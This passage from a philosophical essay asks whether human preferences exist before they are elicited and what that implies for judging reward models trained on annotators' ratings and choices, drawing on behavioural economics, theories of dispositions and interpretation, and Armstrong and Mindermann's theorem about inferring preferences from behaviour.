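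Suppose losses count 2.25 times as much as gains, and let u be the true value of life with back pain. The operation offers a 90% chance of gaining 1 - u and a 10% chance of losing u. If she finds it as good as staying as she is, then 0.9(1 - u) = 2.25 × 0.1 × u, which gives a corrected value of 0.8 instead of 0.9. If losses counted three times as much as gains, the same answer would give 0.75. The full method also corrects for the way people distort probabilities.

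In an experiment, Bleichrodt and colleagues' method removed the discrepancy between the two kinds of question. This is a success for the theory of how the formats differ, but it is weaker evidence about the underlying value. The two formats will agree whenever the correction gets the difference between their biases right, even if a bias they share makes both answers wrong. The same problem affects attempts to make people less sensitive to context in the first place. Carlson and Bond (2006) propose showing people a list of possible features, such as a leather, nylon or rubber bottom on a backpack, so that they notice what they like before they see the options. This may well make their answers steadier, but the answers could still be biased.

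### Whose mistake it is

Bleichrodt and colleagues blame inconsistent answers on "deficiencies in our measurement instruments", not on irrationality in the people they survey. They would prefer to ask people to reconsider those answers, and offer the formula for cases where this is impossible, such as when a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once filled in a survey.

Other behavioural economists attribute the error to the person. Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, argue that people sometimes make choices they would change if they knew all the facts, could reason without limit and had perfect self-control. They want employers and governments to steer people towards better choices while leaving them free to choose otherwise. In their best-known example, cafeteria customers take more of whatever food comes first in the line,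 so the director must decide what to put there.

Sunstein and Thaler say that these customers' true "preferences" do not formally exist, which sounds closer to the view that elicitation creates preferences than to the view that it reveals them. They can avoid a contradiction by distinguishing the preferences people show consistently in their choices, which the customers lack, from the preferences people would act on if they made no errors. But the second kind must then exist and stay the same when the director moves the food. Otherwise, the director cannot use the customers' own judgement to decide where to put the cake.

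### The rational agent inside the shell

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, deny that anyone has shown that a stable preference lies beneath people's answers. They use "preference purification" to mean trying to work out what a person would have preferred without her mistakes. In their view, economists who do this picture a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Bad information, poor calculation and giving in to temptation all come from the shell, while the agent inside has complete and consistent preferences. The economists use psychology to explain the shell but don't explain the agent.

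Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When energy companies sell the same product under complicated tariffs, people often fail to pick the cheapest. It is safe to assume that they wanted to pay less, because price provides an independent ranking to compare their choices with. There is no such ranking for a coffee mug. In one experiment, students given a mug and asked about selling it valued it at a median of $7.12, while students offered a choice between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Both groups could go home with the same things. It seems irrational for the wording to make so much difference, but this doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

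To test whether perfect reasoning would settle such cases, they imagine an ordinary man called Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is displayed more prominently in the cafeteria. SuperReasoner is exactly like Joe except that he knows everything relevant, never miscalculates and has perfect self-control. He knows exactly how the fruit would affect his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he still has to decide how much health is worth how much enjoyment, and no known rule of reasoning fixes the answer. If nothing settles it, he has no preference between the cake and the fruit, and he makes no error by taking whichever catches his eye. His choices would then vary with the display, as Joe's do.

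The argument relies on an account of preference that the philosopher Daniel Hausman developed partly in defence of purification. For Hausman, to prefer one thing to another is to rank it higher after considering everything one thinks relevant. Sound reasoning of this kind rules out rankings that are circular or depend on things like the position of the cake. Hausman accepts that such reasoning may leave some pairs unranked, and those are the pairs for which SuperReasoner follows the display.

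Infante and colleagues get this result by supposing that the value of cake relative to fruit is undetermined. The example therefore shows that a perfect reasoner might have no stable preference, and that varying answers don't prove a mistake. It doesn't show that Joe has no stable preference.

### Hausman's reply

Hausman objected that the critics had made purification look stranger than it is, and suggested two ways to find out what people prefer without assuming an inner agent. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) respond to both in *‘On the Econ within’*.

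His first suggestion is to run experiments that present the options without bias. Infante and colleagues reply that in preference reversals, neither choosing nor pricing looks biased. Someone has to decide which format is unbiased before the experiment can begin, which amounts to choosing a row of the table above.

His second is to look at the rest of Joe's life. If Joe cares a great deal about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges, it seems reasonable to conclude that he really prefers fruit. Infante and colleagues answer that regret also depends on context. Joe regrets the cake when standing in front of the mirror, but if he had reached the cafeteria hungry and without enough money for cake, he might have regretted having to eat the fruit. Asking Joe which of these is his true self doesn't help, because his answer could depend on where he is when asked.

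Hausman's second suggestion withstands this objection better than his first. Whether Joe regrets choosing fruit as well as choosing cake depends on Joe, and Infante and colleagues only imagine the answer. If he regretted choosing cake wherever he was asked and never regretted choosing fruit, that would be evidence of a preference for fruit that his cafeteria choices sometimes fail to express.

A later defence, *The econ within or the econ above*, drops the idea that purified preferences come from a better process of reasoning and appeals instead to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. This avoids the inner agent, because coherence is a standard for judging Joe's attitudes and needn't be produced by anything inside him. But coherence rarely determines a single ranking. Sugden makes this point about expected utility theory, which requires a rational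 person to have consistent preferences but doesn't specify which ones. Joe could become consistent by always taking the fruit or by always taking the cake.

Sugden thinks that corrections like Bleichrodt and colleagues' are still useful if economists stop describing them as the discovery of true preferences. A public health service has to make consistent decisions from inconsistent surveys, so it tidies the data to fit its model, which he calls regularisation. Infante and colleagues compare it to a study of unemployment in which each person must have one home address, although some people have two and some have none. The researchers have to assign those addresses somewhat arbitrarily, and nobody thinks they have discovered where those people really live. A developer who fits a single score to conflicting ratings and choices could also describe the reward model as regularisation, but would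 then have to drop the claim that it had learned what people really want.

### Preferences that wait for an option

Itamar Simonson, who studies consumer choice, also came to defend stable preferences after helping to build the case against them. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2010) recounts that he had concluded in the mid-1990s that buyers often have no preferences at all, but later decided that researchers might have exaggerated how irrational consumers are. He now thinks that people have inherent, long-lasting preferences that can lie dormant until a person meets something that awakens them. His examples include a pillow that he took to at once and the Nintendo Wii's motion-sensitive controller, which people could hardly have asked for before it existed.

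This matters for the sceptical argument because nobody has a ranking of two chatbot answers before reading them. On Simonson's view, an annotator can still discover that she prefers one, much as a child who has never tasted chocolate or broccoli may already be disposed to like the chocolate. Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift (2008) give this example in *The Synthesis of Preference*, a sympathetic commentary, and point out that even the experiments used to show that preferences are constructed depend on existing ones. If a shop adds a product that is clearly worse than one it already sells, more people buy the better one, but only because they can see that it is better.

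They also describe a formula that Simonson and Tversky published in 1993, in which the value of an option x within a set of options S is

V(x, S) = v(x) + θg(x, S)

Here v(x) is the option's stable value, g(x, S) is the effect of the other options, and θ is the weight of that effect. This is the format-bias model with the set of options in place of the format. Working out v requires some assumption about g.

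Kivetz and colleagues admit that it is currently hard to test whether a particular choice came from an inherent preference or from something in the surroundings. Simonson's pillow might have appealed to him because of how the shop displayed it. *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), a reply from defenders of the constructed view, argues that "inherent" is unclear and that construction is compatible with stable preferences. A person who constructs her preference the same way each time will keep reaching the same result. Simonson has also turned to twin studies, where a trait is probably inherited if identical twins resemble each other in it more than fraternal twins do. But an inherited liking for sweet things doesn't determine how much sweetness makes up for a higher price.

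That limit is important because Simonson thinks people's preferences about product features are mostly ordinal, meaning that they want more of a good thing but have no fixed sense of how much more. An annotator might have an inherent preference for correct answers over incorrect ones and polished answers over clumsy ones. These preferences would put A and B above gibberish, but they wouldn't rank A against B, because that requires trading one good feature for another.

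### What the view implies for A, B and C

On this view, the reward model that ranks gibberish first has almost certainly missed a preference. If C's ratings average 1.1, A leads it by 3.8 points, and a format would need a bias larger than that to reverse their true order. No one has reason to think that every format has a bias that large in the same direction.

For A and B, this view gives a firmer verdict than the constructed view, but it is harder to use. If the annotator's underlying preference is for A, the model that ranks B first is wrong, whether its developer trained it on ratings or on choices. If her preference is for B, the model is right in both cases, even if it reached that ranking by mistakenly adding points for length. Critics can therefore say that a reward model matched the ratings perfectly and still missed what she wanted. To show this, they have to argue that the ratings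 were biased towards B by more than 0.5, which her answers alone can't establish.

Any set of answers can be explained by assuming suitable biases, so no answers can count against the view until its defenders say in advance how large the biases are. They could estimate the biases from some pairs of chatbot responses, then use those estimates to correct the ratings and choices for new pairs. If each new pair needed a different, unpredictable correction, "bias" would just be another name for the disagreement between ratings and choices.

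A more direct test could build on the interviews that Bleichrodt and colleagues recommend. Interviewers could show annotators their conflicting answers, give them all the time and information they want, and have half start from their ratings and half from their choices. If a stable preference lies beneath the answers, both halves should end up with about the same ranking. The view would be much less plausible if each half stayed near its starting point, or if people understood the conflict and saw nothing to correct, like the student who called his two ways of judging gambles "sound enough".

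## The view that preferences are dispositions that depend on context

A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Fragility is a disposition, a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. Some philosophers think that a preference is a disposition to choose one option over another in given conditions. If they are right, an annotator can prefer one answer to another before anyone asks her. But she may tend to favor one answer when she compares the two and the other when she rates each alone, and neither tendency has to be a distorted version of the other.

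### What a disposition is

In *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, the philosopher Francesco Guala (2019) defines something as disposed to do B in conditions C if it has properties that would cause it to do B whenever C occurred. People can know about a disposition without knowing those properties. For example, cooks knew that salt dissolves in water long before chemists discovered that water separates it into ions.

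A preference differs from a choice because choices also depend on beliefs. In Guala's example, two men go to the same restaurant, Bella Napoli. Vincent likes it best. Tony would rather eat at Vesuvio but believes it is closed. Similarly, an annotator who can't check the facts in a long, polished answer may choose it over a short one because she believes it is correct. If she would have chosen the short answer had she known the facts, treating her choice as her preference when training a reward model is the same mistake as concluding from Tony's choice that he prefers Bella Napoli.

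The same disposition can also have different causes at different times. Tony once felt sick after eating pepperoni pizza. He refuses it the next time because of a gut feeling, the time after that because he remembers being ill, and eventually out of habit. Guala thinks it is correct each time to say that Tony prefers not to eat it. Explaining his behaviour by his preference is a separate task from explaining the preference by his psychology.

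The dispositional view is consistent with the findings of the reversal experiments. An annotator could work out her answer from scratch every time and still have had a tendency all along to arrive at A. Contrary to the sceptical argument, people would then have preferences before anyone asks, although the argument would still be right that different formats produce different ones.

Explaining a choice by a disposition is informative only if the explanation also predicts what the person would do in other situations. "She chose A because she was disposed to choose A" does not, and is as empty as the explanation Molière mocked, that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Vredenburgh (2023) argues in *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences* that dispositions can support such predictions. Her example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which members of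 two groups live on a grid and move house when too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. When the groups are about the same size, the grid becomes segregated if everyone wants more than a third of their neighbours to be like them, and stays mixed if the threshold is below a third. The model predicts what happens if that threshold changes, without describing anyone's reasons for having it.

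### Tendencies to choose and judgements about what is better

Hausman, who defended the search for people's purified preferences, thinks a preference is a judgement. He calls it a total comparative evaluation, "total" because it covers everything the person considers relevant, so judging A more polite than B is not enough to count as preferring A. The ranking need not be careful or stable, and Hausman accepts that people's rankings often change with context. But an annotator who has never read A or B has not evaluated either, so on his account she seems to have no preference between them yet, only a disposition to form one.

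Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, defends the opposite position, common among economists, that a preference is just an actual or hypothetical choice. People ordinarily explain a choice by saying, for example, that they wanted coffee. But someone may want coffee on most mornings and tea before a stressful meeting, so a theorist who needs preferences to hold in every context has to include the context in the description of each option. An option might then be having coffee on a morning when they aren't running late and there is enough left for their flatmate. Thoma doubts that people have mental attitudes towards anything so specific, especially when they choose without much thought. Hausman replies that treating preferences as independent of context is an idealisation, and that actual choices are no more specific than attitudes.

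Leaving out mental causes also lets the theory cover any consistent chooser, including rats and pigeons. Guala also wants a theory this broad. He counts it as a preference when hermit crabs that receive electric shocks are slower to abandon a good shell than a poor one. Unlike Thoma, he thinks the preference helps cause the choice.

Beliefs are harder to leave out. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that economists must describe a person's options in a way that reflects her beliefs about them. In the blog post *Objects of revealed preference*, Schwarz finds this too vague. Suppose a woman knows that one cup holds water and the other petrol, but is wrong about which is which. "Water" and "petrol" seem to describe her options as she understands them, but if she picks up the petrol, we should not conclude that she prefers it. An annotator may similarly know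 that one of two answers is wrong but be mistaken about which.

### A function from contexts to choices

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, represent a person's choices as a function. Its input is a context and its output is whatever the person chooses there. The context includes the available options and can include other things, such as background music or whether the person is sober. Ratings fit the same scheme if the output can be a number. For the annotator who answers each question many times and never remembers her earlier answers, part of the function looks like this:

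| Context | Her response |
|---|---|
| A and B side by side | A, 60% of the time |
| A alone, on a scale from 1 to 7 | 4.9 on average |
| B alone, on a scale from 1 to 7 | 5.4 on average |

If a stable preference lies beneath the answers, these figures are evidence about a hidden value but can't determine it. The dispositional view holds that there is no hidden value, so a reward model would have to match the function itself.

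Dietrich and List also try to explain why choices change with context. They assume that people respond to certain properties of the options, and illustrate this with guests choosing fruit at a dinner party. Coco takes any piece of fruit unless there is chocolate in the basket. Then the smell makes him hungry, and he takes the biggest piece of fruit. The context changes which properties he cares about. Pauline always cares about size and politeness, and won't take the last apple if she can avoid it, but whether an apple is the last one depends on what else is in the basket. Dietrich and List suggest that framing effects usually work as they do with Coco, while many sensible responses to context are like Pauline's.

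Either pattern could explain the annotator's behavior. The rating scale might draw her attention to polish and away from correctness. Or she might dislike any answer shown beside a shorter one that is adequate, as B is when she sees it with A. A developer could test this by showing her both answers at once and asking her to rate each. B should still get the higher rating if the scale is responsible, but A should get it if A's presence is responsible.

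### One score for two contexts

A reward model gives each answer one score, whatever the format. The scores match her choices only if rA > rB, and they match her ratings only if rB > rA. These can't both be true, so the model must get at least one of her dispositions wrong, however much data the developer collects.

Which one it gets wrong may depend on something nobody thought about. Suppose the developer turns her ratings into pairs, and A has the higher rating in 30% of them. If a share w of the training pairs comes from side-by-side choices and the rest from ratings, A wins in

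0.6w + 0.3(1 - w) = 0.3 + 0.3w

of all pairs. This is more than half only if w is more than two-thirds. With equal amounts of each kind of data, A wins 45% of the time and the best-fitting model puts B ahead by about 0.2. The ranking has changed because of how the developer spent the annotation budget.

A similar problem can arise when each annotator is consistent. Guala describes a hiring committee whose three members rank the candidates Smith, Jones, Brown; Brown, Smith, Jones; and Jones, Brown, Smith. By two votes to one, the committee favours Smith over Jones, Jones over Brown, and Brown over Smith. The voting rule produces this circle even though no member has circular preferences. If three annotators ranked three answers in this way, the Bradley-Terry formula would fit their votes best by giving all three answers the same score. It would then predict an even split on every pair, although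 each pair splits two to one.

A developer could avoid the conflict between choices and ratings by giving the reward model the format as an extra input, so that it produces one score for A in a comparison and another for A alone. Such a model could match both dispositions, but the developer would still have to decide which scores to use when training the chatbot.

### When every detail counts as context

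The economist Amartya Sen imagined a guest who is too polite to take the largest slice of cake. When offered a large, a medium and a small slice, she takes the medium one. If someone else takes the large slice first, she takes the small one. She has picked medium over small and then small over medium, which looks inconsistent unless the medium slice counts as a different option when it is the largest left.

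Unfortunately, this works for any behaviour. Dietrich and List show that if a theorist relabels every option x in context K as the pair (x, K), each option appears in only one context, so some ranking will fit whatever the person does. Even the stamp collector who pays thirty cents to get her own stamp back counts as consistent, because stamp A offered against B is now a different option from stamp A offered against C.

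Past choices also stop being informative. Schwarz points out that if the option someone chose was "an apple on a Monday afternoon in Paris when the alternative was a banana", that option will never appear in a different choice. A reward model whose target was preferences over such options could match every recorded judgement by listing them, but it would have no basis for predicting the next one.

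The philosopher John Broome's remedy is to treat two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. This rule probably counts the two medium slices as different outcomes and ignores irrelevant details of a questionnaire. But it requires a judgement about what people have reason to care about, which no list of their tendencies contains.

Dietrich and List require only that the theorist state in advance which properties could plausibly affect the person's choices, and treat that list as an assumption that may turn out to be wrong. They compare this assumption to the nineteenth-century suggestion that an unseen planet, Vulcan, was disturbing Mercury's orbit. Assuming such a planet could reconcile Newton's theory with Mercury's orbit, but not with all the evidence that later built up against the theory.

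Vredenburgh defines a dispositional preference as a simple rule that leads to the same choice across a type of context, so the types have to be broad enough to recur. This requirement seems to be enough to keep the view from being empty. "Side by side" is a reasonable type if an annotator's choices in that format are about the same next week and the pattern carries over to new pairs of short and long answers. If a developer could explain the annotator's answers only by adding details such as the weekday and the weather, there would be no good reason to think the annotator had a disposition.

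### Tests that hide or change a disposition

In *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions*, Cheng describes a fragile glass with a device that absorbs the shock when it falls. The glass doesn't break, but it is still fragile because the device only masks its fragility. Similarly, an annotator disposed to choose A might pick B because her instructions are to reward detail.

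Masks create a difficulty for the dispositional view. If instructions can mask the annotator's preference for A, perhaps rating answers one at a time always masks it, and she has a single real preference beneath the biases after all. One way to avoid this conclusion is to require that masks be external to the thing that has the disposition. Packaging can mask a glass's fragility, but toughening changes the glass itself so that it isn't fragile. By this rule, the annotator's habit of rewarding polish when she rates answers is part of what she is disposed to do. But the philosopher Lauren Ashwell argues that anyone who believes in masks should accept internal ones too. If Ashwell is right, defenders of the dispositional view need a further argument to show that the habit is part of the annotator's preference rather than a mask.

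A test can also create the disposition it is supposed to detect. Hájek, in *Minkish dispositions*, discusses the philosopher C. B. Martin's example of a dead wire attached to a machine. The machine detects when a conductor touches the wire, and instantly makes the wire live for as long as the contact lasts. Anyone who tests the wire will find that it conducts, but it was dead until then. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, accepts that something can lack a disposition even though it would give the right response if tested. Psychologists who think people construct preferences could similarly say that an annotator would choose A if asked, but only because asking gives her a preference for A.

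The comparison with the wire is imperfect, because the machine is separate from the wire and the annotator's way of working out an answer is part of her. Besides, the wire and the machine together have a lasting tendency to conduct when touched, and anyone about to touch the wire would want to know that. Likewise, it may already be true before the annotator reads A and B that she would usually choose A over B. If so, a reward model that predicts otherwise is wrong, whether or not the tendency counts as a preference.

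The objection is stronger when the effect of a question on her lasts longer. If comparing A with B leaves her impatient with long answers, she may no longer rate B at 5.4. The function then has to account for the questions she has already answered, and her first ratings predict her later ones poorly.

### Which tendency to serve

Even a complete and accurate function includes tendencies that nobody would want an AI system to serve. William, another of Dietrich and List's dinner guests, politely takes a small apple and leaves the only banana, which is bigger. When someone adds a chocolate-covered pear to the basket, the smell makes him forget his manners and take the banana. A host who wants to give William what he prefers can learn from the function that William is disposed to make both choices, but not which one to encourage.

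This is a problem when a developer uses the function as a target, but not when the theory is used to explain behaviour, and Vredenburgh explicitly limits her argument to describing what people do. If annotators favour A in one format and B in another, the developer needs a further reason to count one context more than the other.

Hausman's account doesn't provide that reason either. The annotator may consider different things relevant when comparing than when rating, so she could make one total evaluation in favour of A and another in favour of B.

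### What the view implies for A, B and C

The reward model that ranks gibberish first is wrong about how people are disposed to respond in every elicitation format anyone has tried. People had those dispositions before they saw the answers, so the model has missed preferences that existed before anyone elicited them.

The model that ranks B over A matches how people rate A and B but not how they choose between them. This is true whether its developer trained it on ratings or trained it on choices and got a model that adds points for length. On the constructed view, those two cases differ, because the standard for each model is the set of answers its developer collected. On the dispositional view, people's tendency to choose A in a comparison is a fact about them even if the developer never asked them to compare the two.

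A model that ranked A over B would also miss a disposition, the tendency to rate B higher when people see only one answer. Any single score must miss one of the two dispositions, so a critic of the long replies has to do more than show that the model missed one. The critic has to explain why people's choice of A when they see both answers matters more than their higher separate ratings of B.

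## The view that preferences are the best interpretation of behaviour

A complete list of someone's tendencies doesn't settle which of them to serve. Interpretationist philosophers try to settle this by considering everything she does together. They think she has whatever beliefs, desires and preferences make the best overall sense of her behaviour. An annotator may choose A in a comparison but give B the higher rating. She also asks chatbots her own questions, skims some answers and complains about others. If all this makes most sense on the assumption that she wants short, correct answers and is sometimes distracted by polish, then on this view she prefers A, even if she has no ranking stored in her head.

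### Working out beliefs and desires together

The philosopher Donald Davidson came to interpretation by way of experiments on choice, which he began in the 1950s with Patrick Suppes. A choice depends on both what someone wants and what she believes, so it reveals neither on its own. As Lee (2010) explains in *Reclaiming Davidson's Methodological Rationalism as Galilean Idealization in Psychology*, the two borrowed a solution from Frank Ramsey. Suppose a woman doesn't care which side of a bet she takes. One side pays $11 if some event E happens and nothing if it doesn't, and the other side pays the reverse. If p is how likely she thinks E is, and u is how much she values each sum, then

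p × u($11) + (1 - p) × u($0) = p × u($0) + (1 - p) × u($11)

As long as she values $11 more than nothing, p must be one half. The experimenters could then use bets on E to measure how much she valued other sums. Both steps assume that she maximises expected utility and that her values don't change from one choice to the next.

In later experiments, people's choices grew steadily more consistent, and after six sessions they were almost perfectly so, although nobody had rewarded them or given them feedback. Davidson couldn't construct a formal theory that explained this, and gave up experimental psychology. He came to think that a fair amount of consistency is a condition of having preferences at all. He doubted that anyone could say what would show that a man preferred a to b, b to c, and c to a at the same time, without changing his mind. On this view, an interpreter who sees such choices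 should suspect a mistake.

Choices that look inconsistent can often be interpreted as consistent. *Transitivity of preferences* shows that data from many studies designed to produce circular choices are compatible with people always having a transitive ranking, though not always the same one. But interpreting behaviour as consistent can also hide real effects. Davidson and Suppes counted a person as indifferent if she chose each of two options over the other on different occasions. Lee points out that this rule counts every reversal between logically identical gambles as indifference, so Davidson and Suppes could not have discovered framing effects. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students reversed preferences they had marked as strong, which indifference does not easily explain.

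Lee prefers to treat consistency as Davidson first did, as a simplification, like the frictionless plane in physics, that researchers can correct when the evidence requires it. That seems right for annotators, because Davidson's subjects became consistent by choosing repeatedly, which gives no reason to expect their choices to agree with their ratings.

### Two principles for interpreting Karl

In *Radical Interpretation*, the philosopher David Lewis (1974) imagines someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, but nothing about what Karl believes, wants or means. Lewis asks how the physical facts make it true that Karl wants one thing and not another, rather than how such a person could find out. He answers that Karl's beliefs and desires are the ones that best fit the principles people take for granted about each other. He lists six principles, several of which concern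 Karl's language. Two of the six do most to determine what Karl wants.

The principle of rationalisation requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does. Ideally, each thing he does has at least as much expected utility, given those beliefs and desires, as anything else he could have done. The principle of charity requires that Karl believe and want what the interpreter thinks he ought to, given the life he has led. In Lewis's more careful version, a single set of basic values should produce approximately the interpreter's desires when combined with the interpreter's beliefs, and approximately Karl's desires when combined with Karl's beliefs. Lewis adds "approximately" because upbringing can change basic values too; for example, Karl may have learned to like raw eel.

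An annotator who picks a long answer containing a mistake may like long answers or may think this one is correct, and either would give her a good reason to pick it. Under the principle of charity, an interpreter should favour the second explanation if the interpreter would also want a correct answer and could easily have overlooked the mistake.

### The same behaviour from opposite desires

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an AI developer cannot infer what people want from behaviour alone, without charity. Their proof assumes that the interpreter already knows a person's complete policy, meaning what she would do in every situation, so more observation can't help.

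They then split the policy into two parts. A reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number for how much she wants it. A planner, p, is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all her rationality, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits her if p(R), the policy the planner produces from R, is the one she follows.

Take an annotator who always picks the correct answer A over the gibberish C. At least three pairs fit her.

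| Planner | Reward for picking A | Reward for picking C | What she picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | A |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | -1 | 0 | A |
| Indifferent: takes A whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | A |

In the first row, she wants A and gets it. In the second, she would rather have C but always acts against that preference. In the third, she wants nothing but still picks A.

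The trick works for planners with any mixture of biases. The negative of a planner p, written -p, does with any reward function what p would do with its opposite, so (-p)(R) = p(-R). Reversing both the planner and the reward function therefore leaves the behaviour unchanged, because (-p)(-R) = p(R). The indifferent planner is a bigger problem because it ignores its input. It fits her behaviour with any reward function, so her behaviour can't rule any of them out.

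An AI system that tries to serve a person could fall far short of the best it could have done by her true reward function. This shortfall is called its regret. If the worst possible regret is 100, then whatever the system does, its regret will be at least 50 under some reward function that fits her behaviour.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair (p, R) by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies it. Adding one step, which applies p to R, turns any program that specifies a fitting pair into one that produces the policy, so the policy is at most slightly more complex than the simplest fitting pair.

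A programmer can also go the other way and use a few extra lines of code to turn the policy into absurd pairs of planner and reward. The first pair is the indifferent planner with zero reward. The second combines a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person would do and 0 to everything else, which implies that she only wants to do exactly what she does. The third negates both the planner and the reward of the second. All three are about as simple as the simplest pair that fits the policy.

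Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that a realistic pair is considerably more complex. It has to specify the size of every bias, such as how far an irrelevant number moves the price someone will pay, and why it seems to move the price of chocolate more than the price of wine. This is the weaker half of their case, because a human's policy is enormously complicated too, and the shortest program that produces it might use realistic desires and biases.

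Even so, the realistic pair's negative would be a rival explanation of almost the same length. If every extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability, a pair that is ten bits shorter is about a thousand times more probable. But program length depends on the programming language, and a different, equally sensible language could reverse a ten-bit gap. It would be strange if the choice of language determined whether people want gibberish.

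Counting a program's running time as part of its complexity does not help either. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes the three absurd pairs, but it should let in other absurd pairs that split the complexity more evenly.

One objection is that the argument proves too much, since a similar one seems to work against physics. The theory that the universe began as an empty void, and that its only law is that exactly the events we observe take place, also fits all the evidence. The pairs all give the same predictions of the annotator's behaviour, so somebody who only wants to predict her can use any of them. However, the choice between them matters when deciding what to do for her. An AI system that tried to maximise her reward would give her A on the first reading and C on the second.

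### What interpreters bring with them

People constantly judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions, because they concern which desires are likely and what counts as acting roughly rationally. Lewis's principles are assumptions of this kind, and they differ in how much they exclude.

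Rationalisation excludes the anti-rational readings, since wanting C is no reason to pick A. It doesn't exclude the reading on which a person wants only to do exactly what she does, because she succeeds every time. Even zero reward is somewhat hard to exclude, because all actions tie for best, although such a person would have no positive reason for anything. Charity is better at excluding both readings, since few interpreters want nothing at all, and nobody has a basic desire to click the left-hand button at 3.15 on a particular Tuesday. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas note in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* that Davidson regarded charity as part of what interpretation is. The theorem gives him some support, because without charity or something like it, an interpreter can't tell a person's desires from their opposites.

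The theorem therefore doesn't refute interpretationism, because interpretationists never claimed to work from behaviour alone. But it does undermine the hope that their method is value-free, since what a person prefers depends partly on what it is reasonable to want.

Another reply is to look at how the person reaches a decision. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob has four tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. In this hand the two desires are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. If the procedure in her head estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are good, she wants the money,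 whereas if it estimates them from Bob's manner and calls when they are bad, she wants to flatter him.

Lewis allows his interpreter to use evidence like this, because the physical facts about Karl include what happens in his brain. But this moves part of the problem from interpreting Karl's behaviour to interpreting his brain activity. That activity isn't labelled with what it represents, so someone still has to work out which of it represents the cards and which represents Bob's manner.

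Researchers have also built systems that infer desires and biases together. Armstrong and Mindermann mention some that look for specific biases, such as short-sighted planning. Another starts by assuming a person is rational apart from random noise, then adjusts its planner to fit systematic irrationality. Such systems can work well when their starting assumptions are about right, but a good fit to the behaviour doesn't show that those assumptions are right.

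### When two interpretations are equally good

Charity and rationalisation still leave room for disagreement. Lewis accepts that when no interpretation satisfies every principle perfectly, different compromises may be equally good, as perhaps with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he doesn't accept that two conflicting interpretations could both be perfect. If someone proved that the known principles allowed this, he would conclude that some principles were still undiscovered. He calls this a credo and doesn't argue for it.

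In *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) expects more disagreement and worries less about it. He illustrates his view with images made of 900 dots, in rows of ten black dots followed by ten white, with some dots changed at random. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Describing the stripes and listing the exceptions takes fewer, unless there are too many exceptions. For Dennett, a pattern is real if it allows a description shorter than the full list, whether or not anybody has noticed it. He thinks beliefs and desires are patterns of this kind in what people do, and that they are real because they let us predict people with so little effort. Astrologers also see patterns, but theirs don't produce successful predictions.

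Two people can find different real patterns in the same data. In Dennett's example, Brown and Jones each interpret a woman called Ella. Both predict her behaviour well, and each treats his own failures as noise. They may disagree about what she will order for dinner, or even about whether she will kill herself. If neither does better in the long run, and neither can use the other's successes to improve, Dennett thinks no deeper fact makes one of them right. Davidson had compared rival interpretations to Fahrenheit and Celsius, two scales for the same temperature. Dennett thinks this comparison understates the conflict, because rival interpretations can lead to different predictions.

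On this view, a person's preferences are whatever the best interpretation of her behaviour assigns to her. If several interpretations are equally acceptable, she definitely prefers A to B only if all of them assign her that preference. A reward model misses when its ranking conflicts with every acceptable interpretation. If it conflicts with only some of them, there is no answer to whether it has missed. Steiner's Relative Goodhart also compares inferred values only with other inferred values, but here a model that conflicts with every acceptable interpretation is simply wrong.

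A reward model can also miss an annotator's preferences without getting any single pair wrong. Suppose her behaviour has two acceptable interpretations, one in which she cares most about correctness and one in which she cares most about polish. The model ranks the short, correct answer first for one question and the long, polished answer first for a second question just like it. Each ranking agrees with one of the interpretations, but neither interpretation yields both rankings, so the model as a whole doesn't match any preferences she could be said to have.

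### Gibberish, polish and the rest of her life

The model that ranks gibberish first has missed people's preferences on this view too. An interpreter could defend its ranking only by saying that people want gibberish but act against this desire in every format, which is the anti-rational reading from the table. That reading is consistent with people's behaviour, but the principle of charity rules it out. The conclusion is as secure as it was on the view that preferences are dispositions, though it now depends on an assumption about what people could sensibly want.

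A single annotator's conflicting answers about A and B have at least two decent interpretations. She may prefer A but overrate B when she sees it alone, or she may prefer B but choose A in comparisons because of the prominence effect.

Her other behaviour could help us choose between them. If she often tells chatbots to be brief and never asks them to expand, the second interpretation becomes harder to defend, and enough such evidence would rule it out. The model that ranks B over A would then have missed her preference, even if it predicted all her ratings perfectly. If the rest of her behaviour is just as mixed, there is no fact about which she prefers. On the view that a stable preference lies beneath her answers, she would still prefer either A or B, but nobody could find out which.

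### Who decides what is acceptable

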